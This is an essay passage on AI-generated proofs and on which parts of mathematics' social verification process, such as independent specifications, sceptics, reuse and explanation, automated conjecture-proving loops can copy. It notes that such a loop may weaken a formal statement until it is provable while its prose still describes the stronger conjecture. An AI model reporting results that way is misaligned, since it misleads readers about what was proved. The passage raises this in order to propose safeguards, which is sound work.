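A correct proof can still do harm if it discourages people from working on a subject they do not yet understand. Cohn compares this to technical debt, the programmers' term for the later work that hasty code creates. He thinks current models are much better at solving problems than at explaining the solutions, and that reading their proofs carefully can be awful. Mathematicians also get less credit for clarifying a result than for discovering it, so the clarifying may not get done. Cohn's human example is Shinichi Mochizuki's long published argument for the abc conjecture, which other mathematicians have not been able to follow. Even if the argument is valid, Cohn says, it has not had the influence one would hope for.

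The Fields Medallist Terence Tao thinks the change goes beyond a backlog of proofs waiting to be explained. In *Math 2.0* (2026), he argues that solving open problems used to be a good proxy for the deeper goals of mathematics, because proofs were scarce and finding one usually required new insight. He says this proxy has stopped working now that AI has made proofs abundant. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Tao and 24 other Fields Medallists declared that AI companies were harming mathematics by using its problems as a benchmark.

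Tao's concern applies even if the proofs are correct. In the same slides, he says that mathematicians broadly agree on what counts as a correct proof and that computers can check formal ones. One can therefore accept everything he says about the damage and still rely on the theorems, whereas DeMillo and Lipton deny that an unreadable result is a proof at all.

### Which parts of the social process a loop can copy

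For AI systems, the 1979 paper is most useful as a list of what happens to a theorem after someone has proved it. Most of this doesn't happen by default when a system poses and proves its own conjectures. Machines can do some of it if they differ enough from the prover.

**An independent statement.** De Millo and colleagues argue that proving a program correct has value only if somebody derived the specification independently of the program. If people adjust the program and the specification to fit each other, the match between them means little. An AI system that poses and proves its own conjectures can go wrong in the same way. If it fails to prove a conjecture, it may keep weakening the formal statement until a proof goes through. The final theorem is true, but the description in words may still state the original, stronger conjecture.

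Lakatos's history shows that forbidding such changes would be a mistake, since mathematicians improved Euler's formula by revising it when proofs failed. But a loop can keep every version and have an unrelated model translate each one back into prose, so that a person can look at any difference from the original description. If the loop invented the concept, somebody still has to decide what the concept was supposed to capture.

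Friedman draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic. The sceptic resists each claim until the argument forces them to accept it. Friedman recalls that his teachers played the sceptic even when they didn't disbelieve him.

Machines can fill the role of sceptic well. A kernel checks every step of a formal proof. Other programs can search for counterexamples, try to show that a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, or look for bugs in the kernel itself. The tool that refuted a claim in Buzzard's AI-written notes found an error that he had missed. But the program used as a sceptic should come from a different source than the prover, so that the two are less likely to make the same mistakes, and it should be rewarded only for objections that a third party can confirm, such as an explicit counterexample.

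People become more confident in a theorem when they use it in other fields and nothing goes wrong. This works because they can check some of its consequences in another way. If each use has a 5% chance of exposing a false theorem, 50 independent uses have a 92% chance of exposing it. But if an AI system uses the theorem 50 times to prove more of its own conjectures, and nobody can test those results, the chance of exposing the error may be close to zero.

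A loop can make reuse more informative by giving its theorems to systems that work on other problems. It can also derive numerical predictions from the theorems and check them by direct calculation. If Lean has already checked a theorem, these tests add little evidence that the formal statement is true, but they can reveal that it means something unexpected.

AI can already do part of the work of restating and explaining proofs. The Mastodon account theHigherGeometer quotes a commentator who found most of OpenAI's papers hard to read, even for experts. The commentator reports that a colleague asked Claude for a better-written version of one of them and got one. But clearer writing also makes mistakes more persuasive, so a loop that poses and proves its own conjectures needs a way to test whether an explanation fits the proof.

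Hamami and Morris (2023), writing about people in *Understanding in Mathematics*, describe understanding a proof as reconstructing the plan behind it. Their account suggests a possible test, which is to give an unrelated prover the explanation but not the proof. If its pass rate in Lean rises from 2 in 32 without the explanation to 20 in 32 with it, the explanation probably contains much of the plan. This would show that the explanation helps a machine, but readers would still have to judge whether it helps people.

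If a different system cites a theorem while working on its own problems, that is better evidence of the theorem's usefulness than the conjecturer's own rating. But the other system may have inherited similar preferences, and someone or something still has to choose its problems. Tao (2026) wrote in September that identifying a promising problem had become the scarce resource. If the aim is to increase human understanding, people have to decide what they want to understand.

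If a specialist needed a week for each of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, reading them would take about 15 work-years. Reading just the statements of STP's 3.6 million conjectures, at five minutes each, would take one person almost 170 work-years. Human reading therefore has to come last, after machines have discarded the theorems that are vacuous, repeat known results or are not useful to any other system.

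DeMillo and Lipton propose that anyone whose AI has solved an important problem submit an abstract to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, which accepts all reasonable abstracts, and send a person to explain the result and answer questions. They ask for only one good theorem.

This is a sensible test of whether anybody understands a result, and the audience's questions might well expose a bad definition. But it can't reliably show that the proof is correct, since no audience can check millions of lines in an afternoon, and Kempe's flawed proof would probably have passed. A loop's developers could use independent checkers to decide which theorems are safe to build on, and present at the meeting only the few that somebody can explain.
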